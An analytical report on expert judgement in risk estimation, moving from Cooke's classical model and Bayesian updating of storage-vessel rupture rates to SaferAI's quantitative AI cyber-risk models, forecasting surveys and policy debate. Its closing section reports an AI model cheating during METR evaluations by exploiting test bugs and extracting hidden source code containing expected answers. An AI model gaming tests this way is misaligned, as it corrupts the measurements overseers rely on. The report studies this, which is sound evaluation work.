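The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined result the best score, then averages the experts' probability distributions using the resulting weights. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor.

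### How well the weights work

By 2006 analysts had used the model with 45 panels, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports that the weighted combination scored higher than both the best expert and an equally weighted average on 27 panels. On another 15, a single expert received all the weight. The equally weighted average scored highest on one panel, about ammonia, and the best expert scored highest on the other two.

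Two of the panels worked on equipment at DSM, a Dutch chemical company. For flange leaks, ten experts answered eight seed questions. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.66, against 0.53 for equal weights. The gap in information scores was larger, at 1.37 against 0.81. For crane risks, the calibration scores were 0.84 for the weighted combination and 0.50 for equal weights. The expert with the best combined score had a calibration score of only 0.005, so relying on that person alone would have been a mistake.

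The individual scores are the most worrying result for users of handbook rates. If experts were perfectly calibrated, about one in twenty would score below 0.05, but Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in the older studies did. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found 75% among 453 experts, some of them from the same studies. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate. These people knew their subjects, but most misjudged how far wrong they might be. There is little reason to assume the engineers who set the vessel rate would have done better.

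*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out a flaw in the early comparisons between weighting schemes. Cooke and Goossens judged the result with the same formula and the same questions they had used to set the weights, which gave those weights an advantage.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed half of this problem. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the result on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Their advantage was smaller on new questions, where their combined score averaged 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

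The weighted combinations' advantage also came only from their informativeness score. On new questions they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted combinations, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. This is not clearly an improvement for a failure frequency, because a planner who already has to deal with false precision might prefer a wider range that contains the true value more often.

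Other tests had given mixed results. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies but not with 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out single questions is biased against performance weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards whoever answered it badly. The effect is real, but Cooke is defending his own method, and he and his colleagues did most of the validation.

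*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* used data from 530 experts and measured the accuracy of a single predicted value instead of the model's own score. Taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 65% over simply combining the experts' medians, while an equally weighted distribution improved them by 46%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for a range. That step is easy to copy, whereas a full study takes one to three months of work.

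Calleo's simulations, in which the truth was known, suggest that the threshold α may make predictions worse. Weights calculated without α reduced prediction errors on new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding α gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and left little or no gain. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's related objection that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

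### Choosing the test questions

In *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions*, Ale describes a project to find out whether firefighters, mathematics students or students of other subjects knew most about firefighting. The students of other subjects scored best. He concludes that the choice of seed questions is critical, and that the questions should be relevant to the field but have no publicly known answers.

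By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Cooke and Goossens, experienced teachers at a training institution did significantly better than their students on both scores when answering technical questions. The two results are compatible if the teachers' questions tested what teachers know and the firefighters' questions did not test what firefighters know. Cooke and Goossens admit that they once asked experts about something the experts did not know. They asked specialists in space debris how many pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, but the specialists had no year-by-year knowledge.

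Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the near future in the experts' own field, such as a figure in an official report due the next month. They use past facts from a neighbouring field only as a last resort. Finding suitable questions is a serious difficulty for vessel ruptures, because the best seed question would be the rupture rate of another class of storage vessel, and nobody knows that either. An analyst could ask how many leaks the European gas companies will report next year, or how many LPG tanks Italian inspectors will record as failed. But these events are much more common than ruptures, and someone who estimates leaks well may not estimate ruptures well.

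Cooke and Goossens accept that if nobody can find seed questions relevant to the target, the analyst should abandon performance weighting. A panel can fail even with relevant questions. On the panel for the movement of radioactivity through soil, all four experts scored about 0.0001, and so did every combination of them. A reanalysis found no satisfactory explanation.

In *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft*, Goossens, Cooke and colleagues describe a study of landfills in which specialists were reluctant to give failure probabilities because there was too little field evidence. The researchers instead showed them many pairs of failures and asked which failure in each pair was more likely. This method produces a ranking, which the analyst can turn into numbers if a few of the failures have measured rates, but it does not produce a range of uncertainty. Vessel specialists could probably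 rank storage tanks, reactors and road tankers by likelihood of failure more honestly than they could assign each a rate.

Seed questions also overlap in what they test. If several come from one database with an unusual reporting rule, an expert who does not know the rule gets them all wrong for the same reason. Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions in three social science studies carried the information of only 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figures depend on how one models the overlap. Even a mild overlap, equivalent to losing a fifth of the questions, would move more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the published studies.

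Ale's other objection is that experts who know the system can exploit it by widening their intervals until the true answer is sure to be inside. The formulas show how much this could change an expert's weight. If the expert in the table with six misses in ten had given ranges as narrow as the 0.5 to 2 cpm in the earlier example, the weight would be 0.0018 × 1.40, or 0.0025. If the expert widened the ranges to a factor of 100 and caught every answer, it would be 0.55 × 0.37, or 0.20, which is 80 times as much. But if an expert who had scored 0.83 with the narrow ranges did the same, that expert's weight would fall from 1.16 to 0.20.

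Widening their ranges therefore helps mainly experts who were overconfident, and they ought to widen them. It helps less when there are more questions, because an expert whose ranges catch all of 50 answers gets a calibration score of only 0.015. It would be cheating, however, to give wide ranges on the seed questions and narrow ones on the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that experts can recognise some seed questions. The analyst can detect this cheating by comparing each expert's information scores on the two sets of questions.

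### Updating a judged rate with failure records

In his slides Ale also recommends dealing with uncertainty "the Bayesian way". A Bayesian analyst expresses the initial opinion as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and revises it as records arrive. For a rare event that follows the Poisson distribution, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution. It has two settings, a shape a and an amount of experience b, and its density is proportional to

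λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

where λ is the failure rate. The mean is a ÷ b. After n failures in T vessel-years, the revised opinion is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and experience b + T. The new mean is

(a + n) ÷ (b + T)

The prior thus acts like a hypothetical record of *a* failures in *b* vessel-years. A shape of 0.5 with 500,000 vessel-years is equivalent to half a rupture in that time, and its mean is 1 cpm, the Dutch rate. This prior is weak, with a 90% range from 0.004 to 3.8 cpm.

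Another analyst might start from COVO's range of 0.63 to 46 cpm and read it as a 90% range. A gamma distribution with shape 1 and a mean of 15 cpm comes close to that range. The table shows how the same records change both analysts' opinions.

| Record | Mean and 90% range, starting at 1 cpm | Mean and 90% range, starting at 15 cpm |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0 (0.004–3.8) | 15 (0.8–45) |
| No failures in 10,000 vessel-years | 0.98 (0.004–3.8) | 13 (0.7–39) |
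| One failure in 10,000 vessel-years | 2.9 (0.3–7.7) | 26 (4.6–62) |
| No failures in 1,000,000 vessel-years | 0.33 (0.001–1.3) | 0.94 (0.05–2.8) |

Ten thousand vessel-years without a failure, which a site with 20 vessels would need five centuries to accumulate, barely change either analyst's estimate. The estimates still differ by a factor of 13, and each analyst could truthfully say that theirs takes account of the latest data. A single failure triples the lower estimate, so with records this short the result depends on the initial judgement and on luck. The two estimates come within a factor of three of each other only after a million vessel-years.

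Long records do not remove judgement either. O'Donnell and colleagues claimed 3.36 million failure-free vessel-years for large LPG tanks, which would give means of 0.13 and 0.29 cpm for the two starting opinions. Nussey accepted a third of those vessel-years, which would raise the means to 0.31 and 0.84 cpm. Deciding which vessels count as similar therefore affects the result about as much as the starting opinion does.

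A prior that is too narrow gives much worse results. Suppose a committee is sure of its estimate of 1 cpm and chooses a shape of 50 with 50 million vessel-years, which gives a 90% range of 0.78 to 1.24 cpm. It is claiming the equivalent of 50 observed ruptures, in about 15 times the experience that O'Donnell and colleagues could find. If five vessels then ruptured in a million vessel-years, the estimate from the wider prior would rise from 1 to 3.7 cpm, but the committee's would rise only to 1.08, with a range of 0.85 to 1.33. Nearly all of that precision would come from the committee's original opinion, although the result would look like a careful measurement. Five ruptures were very unlikely on the committee's own assumptions (about 1 in 250), so it should reconsider the prior, but the updating formula doesn't include that check.

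Ale still calls 1 cpm "the best guess". Whether he is right depends partly on whether that means the most likely value, the median or the mean. Suppose opinion about the rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90% of it inside COVO's range. The most likely rate is then 0.98 cpm, almost exactly the Dutch figure. The median is 5.4 cpm, and the mean is about 13 cpm because the small chance of a very high rate pulls the mean up. There is no sign that the COVO analysts reasoned this way, and the range itself is doubtful. But someone could defend 1 cpm as the most likely value and still expect, on average, many more ruptures than that.

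### From a range to a decision

To use a range in a decision, the analyst can first calculate the critical frequency, at which the answer changes. For a house where a rupture has probability P of killing someone, this is the legal limit divided by P, so the Dutch limit of 1 cpm and P = 0.3 give 3.3 cpm. The house is acceptable if the whole range is below this value and unacceptable if the whole range is above it. If the range includes the critical frequency, the evidence allows both answers and the decision is indeterminate.

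If only ruptures are counted, HSE's range of 2 to 6 cpm would divide the land around a vessel into three zones. Houses would be acceptable where P is below 0.17 and unacceptable where it is above 0.5, and the decision would be open in between. The official rates for losing a vessel's contents span a wider range, from the Flemish 0.64 cpm to the Dutch 11 cpm with the excluded causes. With that range, the undecided zone would reach from P = 0.09 to the vessel, because at 0.64 cpm the risk stays below the limit even where a rupture would be certain to kill, so no house could be refused with confidence because of ruptures alone.

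With a probability distribution, an analyst can calculate the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. For the house with P = 0.3, that chance is 7% if the analyst starts from a mean of 1 cpm and 80% if the analyst starts from 15 cpm. Ten thousand failure-free vessel-years would barely change either figure. A million would reduce them to 0.2% and 3%, and most planners would then accept the house whichever mean they started from. Before paying for more data, an authority can do a similar calculation to see whether any record it could realistically collect would settle the question.

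In the undecided band someone has to choose a rule, because the same knowledge can produce either a pass or a fail. For the analyst who started from 1 cpm and then saw one failure in 10,000 vessel-years, the house passes if the rule uses the mean of 2.9 cpm, which gives a risk of 0.88 cpm, but fails if it uses the upper end of the range, 7.7 cpm, which gives a risk of 2.3 cpm.

There is a good argument for the mean. If individual risk is the probability that a person dies within a year, and the rate is uncertain, that probability is P times the mean rate. The argument for a cautious upper value is that an error in a generic frequency applies to every tank in the country. A rate that is too low therefore understates the risk to thousands of households at once, and the error does not cancel out across sites. RIVM already prefers the 95% bound when it derives a new frequency.

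Either rule would be better than a single number when nobody can tell how conservative it is. Cooke and Goossens want the parties in an expert study to agree on the method before they see its result. The same condition would suit the choice between these rules, because a municipality that already knows which houses are in the undecided band has a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

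## Expert probabilities in AI risk models

Engineers estimating how often a storage vessel ruptures can start from records of past ruptures, but analysts estimating the risks of advanced AI often have no such records. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that little data directly links actual harm to AI systems. They rely on expert judgement instead, as the nuclear industry does for accidents that have never occurred.

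### How the models are built

The method, which Murray and colleagues developed at the research organisation SaferAI, resembles a QRA. The analyst chooses a scenario, splits it into steps and estimates each one. For cyberattacks, four factors give the expected harm:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The analyst first estimates these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a certain ability, usually measured by a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Analysts call this change "uplift". Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, so a computer draws a value for each factor from these ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. This Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution of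 possible yearly harm.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. An assessor who judged these at 80%, 10% and 5% would get 0.4%. Wisakanto and colleagues then place the result in a broad band rather than report an exact figure, which avoids some false precision.

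In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They published the full baseline for one, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

| Factor, without help from AI | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
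|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and who do not | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

They put the probability of success at 6.4%, so the most likely values give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

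### Where the ten groups came from

Murray and colleagues derived the figure of ten criminal groups from an assumed total of affiliates, the partners who carry out attacks with ransomware that they rent from its makers.

| Step | Groups left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | 700 | Assumed: 150 for each of three large operators, 50 for each of five others |
| Affiliates that are ten-person groups | 200 | Assumed to be one-third, then rounded down |
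| Groups that attack companies of this size | 80 | 40%; one dataset puts 39% of victims in this size class |
| Groups that both encrypt and steal data | 32 | 40%, from one of several conflicting reports |
| Groups that get in through a software flaw | 10 | 29%, from an industry survey, then rounded up |

The starting figure of 700 affiliates is the weakest. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 ransomware operators exist, but count the affiliates of only eight. If each of the other 72 had five affiliates, the total would be 1,060. The figure of 150 affiliates for a large operator is better supported, since LockBit, once the biggest, had about 190.

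Some of the percentages also describe attacks, but the calculation applies them to groups. If 40% of attacks hit companies of a certain size, all 200 groups might be making some of those attacks. The calculation would then have to keep every group and reduce the number of attempts by each, rather than remove 60% of the groups.

Murray and colleagues calculated the range of 1 to 40 by varying the shares but keeping the 700 affiliates fixed, so the range leaves out the uncertainty about that starting figure. They also used 32% for the last step of the range calculation, compared with 29% in the main calculation, and do not explain the difference.

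The estimate of 200 attempts a year relies partly on a figure that treats affiliates as individual people. Murray and colleagues weighed three figures: 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need a success to stay motivated. For the 350, they used reports that mostly give three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, but they treated these as three or four per person and multiplied by ten for a ten-person group. By their own count, the 700 affiliates comprise about 3,000 people, an average of more than four each. Correcting for this would reduce the 350 to about 80.

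Two criminal cases support four to six attacks a year per person, although prosecutors may have chosen unusually active offenders. The effect on the result is limited because Murray and colleagues gave most weight to the figure of 150 and their range starts at 75.

They also compared their result with reported ransom payments. If every affiliate member earned as much as the people in their ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, close to the $813 million that one firm reported for 2024. This is a useful test of the attempts, success rate and ransom size taken together, but it can't test the number of groups. Assuming 20 groups instead of 10 would double both the groups' total income and the number of people sharing it, so the worldwide estimate would stay the same.

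The figure of ten groups is therefore about as poorly sourced as the Dutch vessel rate. But Murray and colleagues published every step, including the doubtful ones, so a critic can replace the 700 and recalculate, which nobody can do with COVO's division by ten.

### How multiplying widens the range

The 6.4% chance of success is itself a product. Of the eleven steps in the attack, Murray and colleagues treat two as certain, and judge the other nine from security reports and common sense:

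0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

The widest range for any step is 20% to 90%, a factor of 4.5. But multiplying the nine low values gives 0.11%, and multiplying the nine high values gives 43%, almost 400 times as much.

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Suppose that Rᵢ is the high value of factor i divided by its low value, and that opinion about each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ratio R for the whole product is then

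ln R = √((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + … + (ln Rₙ)²)

The table adds one factor at a time, with the two kinds of damage combined.

| Factors multiplied | High ÷ low, independent errors | High ÷ low, all errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nine attack steps | 12 | 390 |
| And damage per attack | 20 | 2,100 |
| And attempts per group | 35 | 14,000 |
| And number of groups | 170 | 560,000 |

Murray and colleagues' own simulation, for attackers using the best AI of late 2025, gives a range of $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. Its inputs differ somewhat from the baseline, but the range is about as wide as in the independent case. Knowing the exact number of attacker groups would reduce the factor in the table from 170 to 35. Police data on that number could therefore improve the estimate more than a better opinion on any single attack step.

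The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If small companies defend themselves worse than the analysts believe, nearly every step of the attack is easier than they think. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing all the values in one simulated run from the same expert. This preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism, but it does not help if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

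Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds between them. If the three probabilities vary independently, the average probability of disaster is 12.5%, although it is below 1% in half of the cases. If they are always high together or low together, the average rises to 36.5%. An expert asked about one step at a time would give the same answers in both situations, because each step still has an average probability of 50%.

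In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when the distribution is skewed like this. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Even if he is right about the 3%, that figure can understate the risk that matters for a decision, because expected harm depends on the average, which includes the unlikely cases with a high risk. In the invented example, the one case in eight where all three steps have a 90% probability accounts for almost three-quarters of the average.

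Multiplying the most likely values is also unreliable. For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, the most likely values of the attack steps multiply to 11%, or to under 4% including the chance that the victim pays, but the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values for this reason, and note that their baseline of $102 million is a simple multiplication.

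### Five experts and a range of 40 to 65%

The ransomware baseline came mostly from documents, but there were none on the effect of AI, so SaferAI asked people to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the individual answers from an earlier pilot, which show in detail how this works.

The experts estimated how likely a criminal group is to succeed in creating malicious software with the help of an AI system, assuming that a given task was the hardest the system could solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

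Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. Of the seven who finished, Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts met online for two hours in two groups and had 15 minutes for each task. They read a description written with the help of an AI model, gave an estimate, discussed it within their group and revised it.

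Murray and colleagues told everyone that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study that was still unpublished. The table gives the final answers of the five experts whose records in the appendix are complete.

| Fastest human time for the hardest task | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
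| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

In their summary, Murray and colleagues write that an AI system able to solve the whole benchmark would raise the chance of success to 40–65%. For the hardest task, three of the five experts' answers are above that range and the other two are below it. The range probably describes the curve they fitted to the averages, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which was 38–75%.

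The first finding in the paper's summary is that experts differed widely, and the paper plots the two groups separately. The average of 58% matches neither group's view. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use such a system well.

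The five answers are also closer to two independent opinions than to five. Each expert heard only their own group's arguments, and by the last task the answers within each group were at most five points apart. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had made them think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

Knowing why experts disagree may be more useful than the probability they estimate. If they disagree about whether people who solve hacking puzzles with AI also write better malware, researchers could test this, and the result would favour one side's argument. No such test could settle the disagreement if the experts gave only their probabilities.

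For the later ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Some questions required them to extrapolate far beyond what the benchmarks measured. For example, they had to judge from an AI system's performance on cryptography puzzles whether it would help criminals negotiate a ransom, and many found this hard. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for easy and difficult tasks.

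To see whether these experts recognised the limits of their knowledge, Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's range with the distance of the expert's best guess from the group average. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others, and some hardly did. Unlike the seed questions in Cooke's model, this comparison does not test whether the group was right.

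### Language models in place of experts

Nine specialists could cover only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these estimates together could make the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore poor evidence that the two methods agree on the risk.

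The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suspect the five characters were too similar. If so, the narrow range reflects one language model answering five times, like the five copies of one vessel survey in HSE's bibliography.

In two scenarios, including espionage by states, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' argument that present tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The other cause is statistical. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For the distribution used for quantities, the mean is

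mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert claims more certainty by narrowing the range to 8–12, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter, although the most likely value has not changed.

The summary includes little of this uncertainty. The opening pages report that AI raised the risk in seven of nine scenarios, but they don't say by how much. The charts of how much AI multiplies the risk mark only the middle half of the distribution. A later chart shows the whole distribution of total risk for every scenario, but the figures for the 90% range in the ransomware scenario are in the last table of the appendix. However, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, a warning that most handbooks of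 failure frequencies don't give.

### What the surveys measure

In surveys, experts give the answer directly instead of working through the steps, and their answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, they reached 50% only in 2116. A machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, so the 69-year difference is hard to explain as a considered view. The answers were also unstable over time. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before, and the second was 48 years earlier.

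The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, made a reporting error that changed the meaning of a number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel of AI experts and other forecasters, which it has surveyed since June 2025. In a question about the speed of AI progress by 2030, the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23%.

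The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid", and first reported the average answer as a plain probability. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average answer can differ greatly from the probability that most of the panel would choose "rapid". If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability of a majority would be zero. If the experts instead expected the panel to be unanimous and gave "rapid" a 23% chance, both figures would be 23%.

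*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also warns that experts may overestimate a risk after a prominent failure, or because people discuss it a lot. Safety specialists had a similar problem after the liquefied-gas scare in Rotterdam, but they could at least look up how many tankers had exploded.

### Forecasters tested against events

Few of these forecasts can be checked yet. One exception is a set of predictions about AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

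This is a respectable result, and better evidence of good judgement than most vessel specialists could offer about themselves. It supports the forecasters' views on how quickly AI systems improve over a year, but gives much less support to their views on disaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone can be good at predicting test scores and still be wrong about whether a capable system would be dangerous. The forecasters' error on public attention is also a small reason to doubt their views on disaster, because society's reaction to AI affects the risk.

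The participants were also unrepresentative of experts. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do everything better than people by 2030. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to enter such a contest, and they will do well in it if progress that year is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and their accuracy there persisted over several years. Their judgement has been tested, unlike that of the engineers behind the vessel rate. But as with Cooke's seed questions, the value of the test depends on how closely it resembles the target, and a question about next year's election has little in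 common with one about the effects of a technology that does not yet exist.

### Numerical limits in AI rules

The Dutch vessel rate was influential because planners could compare the calculated risk with a legal limit of 1 cpm. At the end of 2025, AI rules had hardly any such limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do and attach protective measures to each threshold. The companies did not set thresholds for the risk itself, so they needed to show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, but not how much damage per year would be acceptable.

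The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic modelling of how harm could arise, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues. It singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. SaferAI designed its method for all four but has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

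Murray, Barrett and colleagues want regulators to set numerical limits, as they do in aviation. There, failures that prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Under a similar limit for AI, a company could claim 90% confidence that expected damage stays below a certain sum.

The ransomware model shows why such a limit would be hard to apply now. If a regulator allowed at most $1 billion of expected damage a year from this scenario, the range of $8.8 million to $1.7 billion would include both acceptable and unacceptable values. The same would be true of a $100 million limit. The company and the regulator would probably argue about the number of criminal groups, and the company would benefit from a low estimate.

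Capability thresholds avoid this argument because testing a model on a set of tasks gives a repeatable score. But someone still has to judge which score is dangerous, and that judgement relies on a probability that the threshold leaves unstated. The two groups in the pilot study disagreed about which score was dangerous.

### Whether policy should use the numbers

The sharpest dispute is over the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that governments cannot just wait for proof, which may come too late, but argue that the available estimates are no basis for the priorities governments have to set.

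*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, summarises part of the position it answers, which is that forecasts of distant, unique or rare events should not guide policy unless the system involved is purely physical. An astronomer can calculate from an asteroid's orbit whether it will hit the Earth, but nobody has equations for how companies, governments and criminals will use an AI system that does not exist yet.

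Taken literally, this rule would also exclude much of chemical QRA, because vessel ruptures are rare and operating errors are not purely physical. But millions of pressure vessels are in service, so records can at least rule out a high rupture rate. The absence of disasters also sets an upper bound on some AI risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how frequent they can be. If there had been none in 30 years, the 95% upper bound would be one every ten years. This bound holds only if conditions stay the same, and the concern is that AI will change them.

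Hickman defends explicit probabilities mainly because they allow accountability. If people state their beliefs as numbers, others can later see who was accurate about AI progress. She regards probabilities as one tool alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions, so someone could accept her position and still give probabilities little weight. Accountability works well for predictions about next year's AI systems, but it can only be indirect for predictions about extinction, because nobody would be left to score forecasters who underestimated the risk.

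Defenders also argue that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly probability p of the disaster satisfies

0.5 × p × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

which means that p must be above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the probability were lower. Stating the 0.2% at least gives critics something to attack.

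The weakness in this argument is that the halving is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies restricting AI are likely to increase the risk of disaster. If they are right, the rule is bad whatever p is, and debating p distracts from the more important question of what the rule would do. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, replies that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. He concludes only that unreliable forecasts do not justify leaving AI unrestricted, not that governments should restrict it.

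Englander's reply weakens their claim about restrictions but not their more practical advice, which is to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. A risk modeller quoted in a newsletter by Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, makes a similar point. He wants to start with the decision and find the probability at which it would change, because an estimate matters only in relation to a specific choice. The same procedure gives the critical frequency for a house beside a tank.

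Experts who say 1% and 20% should both support the invented safety rule, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20, as long as they accept that it halves the risk. Two experts who say 0.1% and 1% should reach opposite decisions, although their estimates are closer. Some policies would be worthwhile at almost any estimate, such as requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, if this costs little. A ban on training more powerful systems would cost far more, so its critical probability would be much higher and would probably lie in the middle of the range where experts disagree.

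## Measured inputs to AI risk estimates

Nobody could measure the vessel rate, but researchers can measure some of the quantities that the SaferAI panels had to estimate, such as how long a task an AI system can finish or how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory. A risk model that uses these measurements still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide what the tests count. The results are also often less exact than the single figures people quote from them.

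### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the ability of AI systems as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. Its staff give the system software tasks that people have also done, and measure a task's length by how long people take to do it.

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the time horizon of an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

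| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe one model on one set of tasks. By comparison, Technica's re-reading of the British vessel failures changed the rate by a factor of 6.5. The interval in the middle row is wide because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks.

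Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success is worse, because copying a hidden answer is no evidence that the model could have produced it. But a modeller who wants to know what criminals could do with the system might care about this skill at finding bugs. The right scoring rule depends on how the number will be used, so a time horizon should be reported with its rule, just as the Dutch vessel rate should be with its list of excluded causes.

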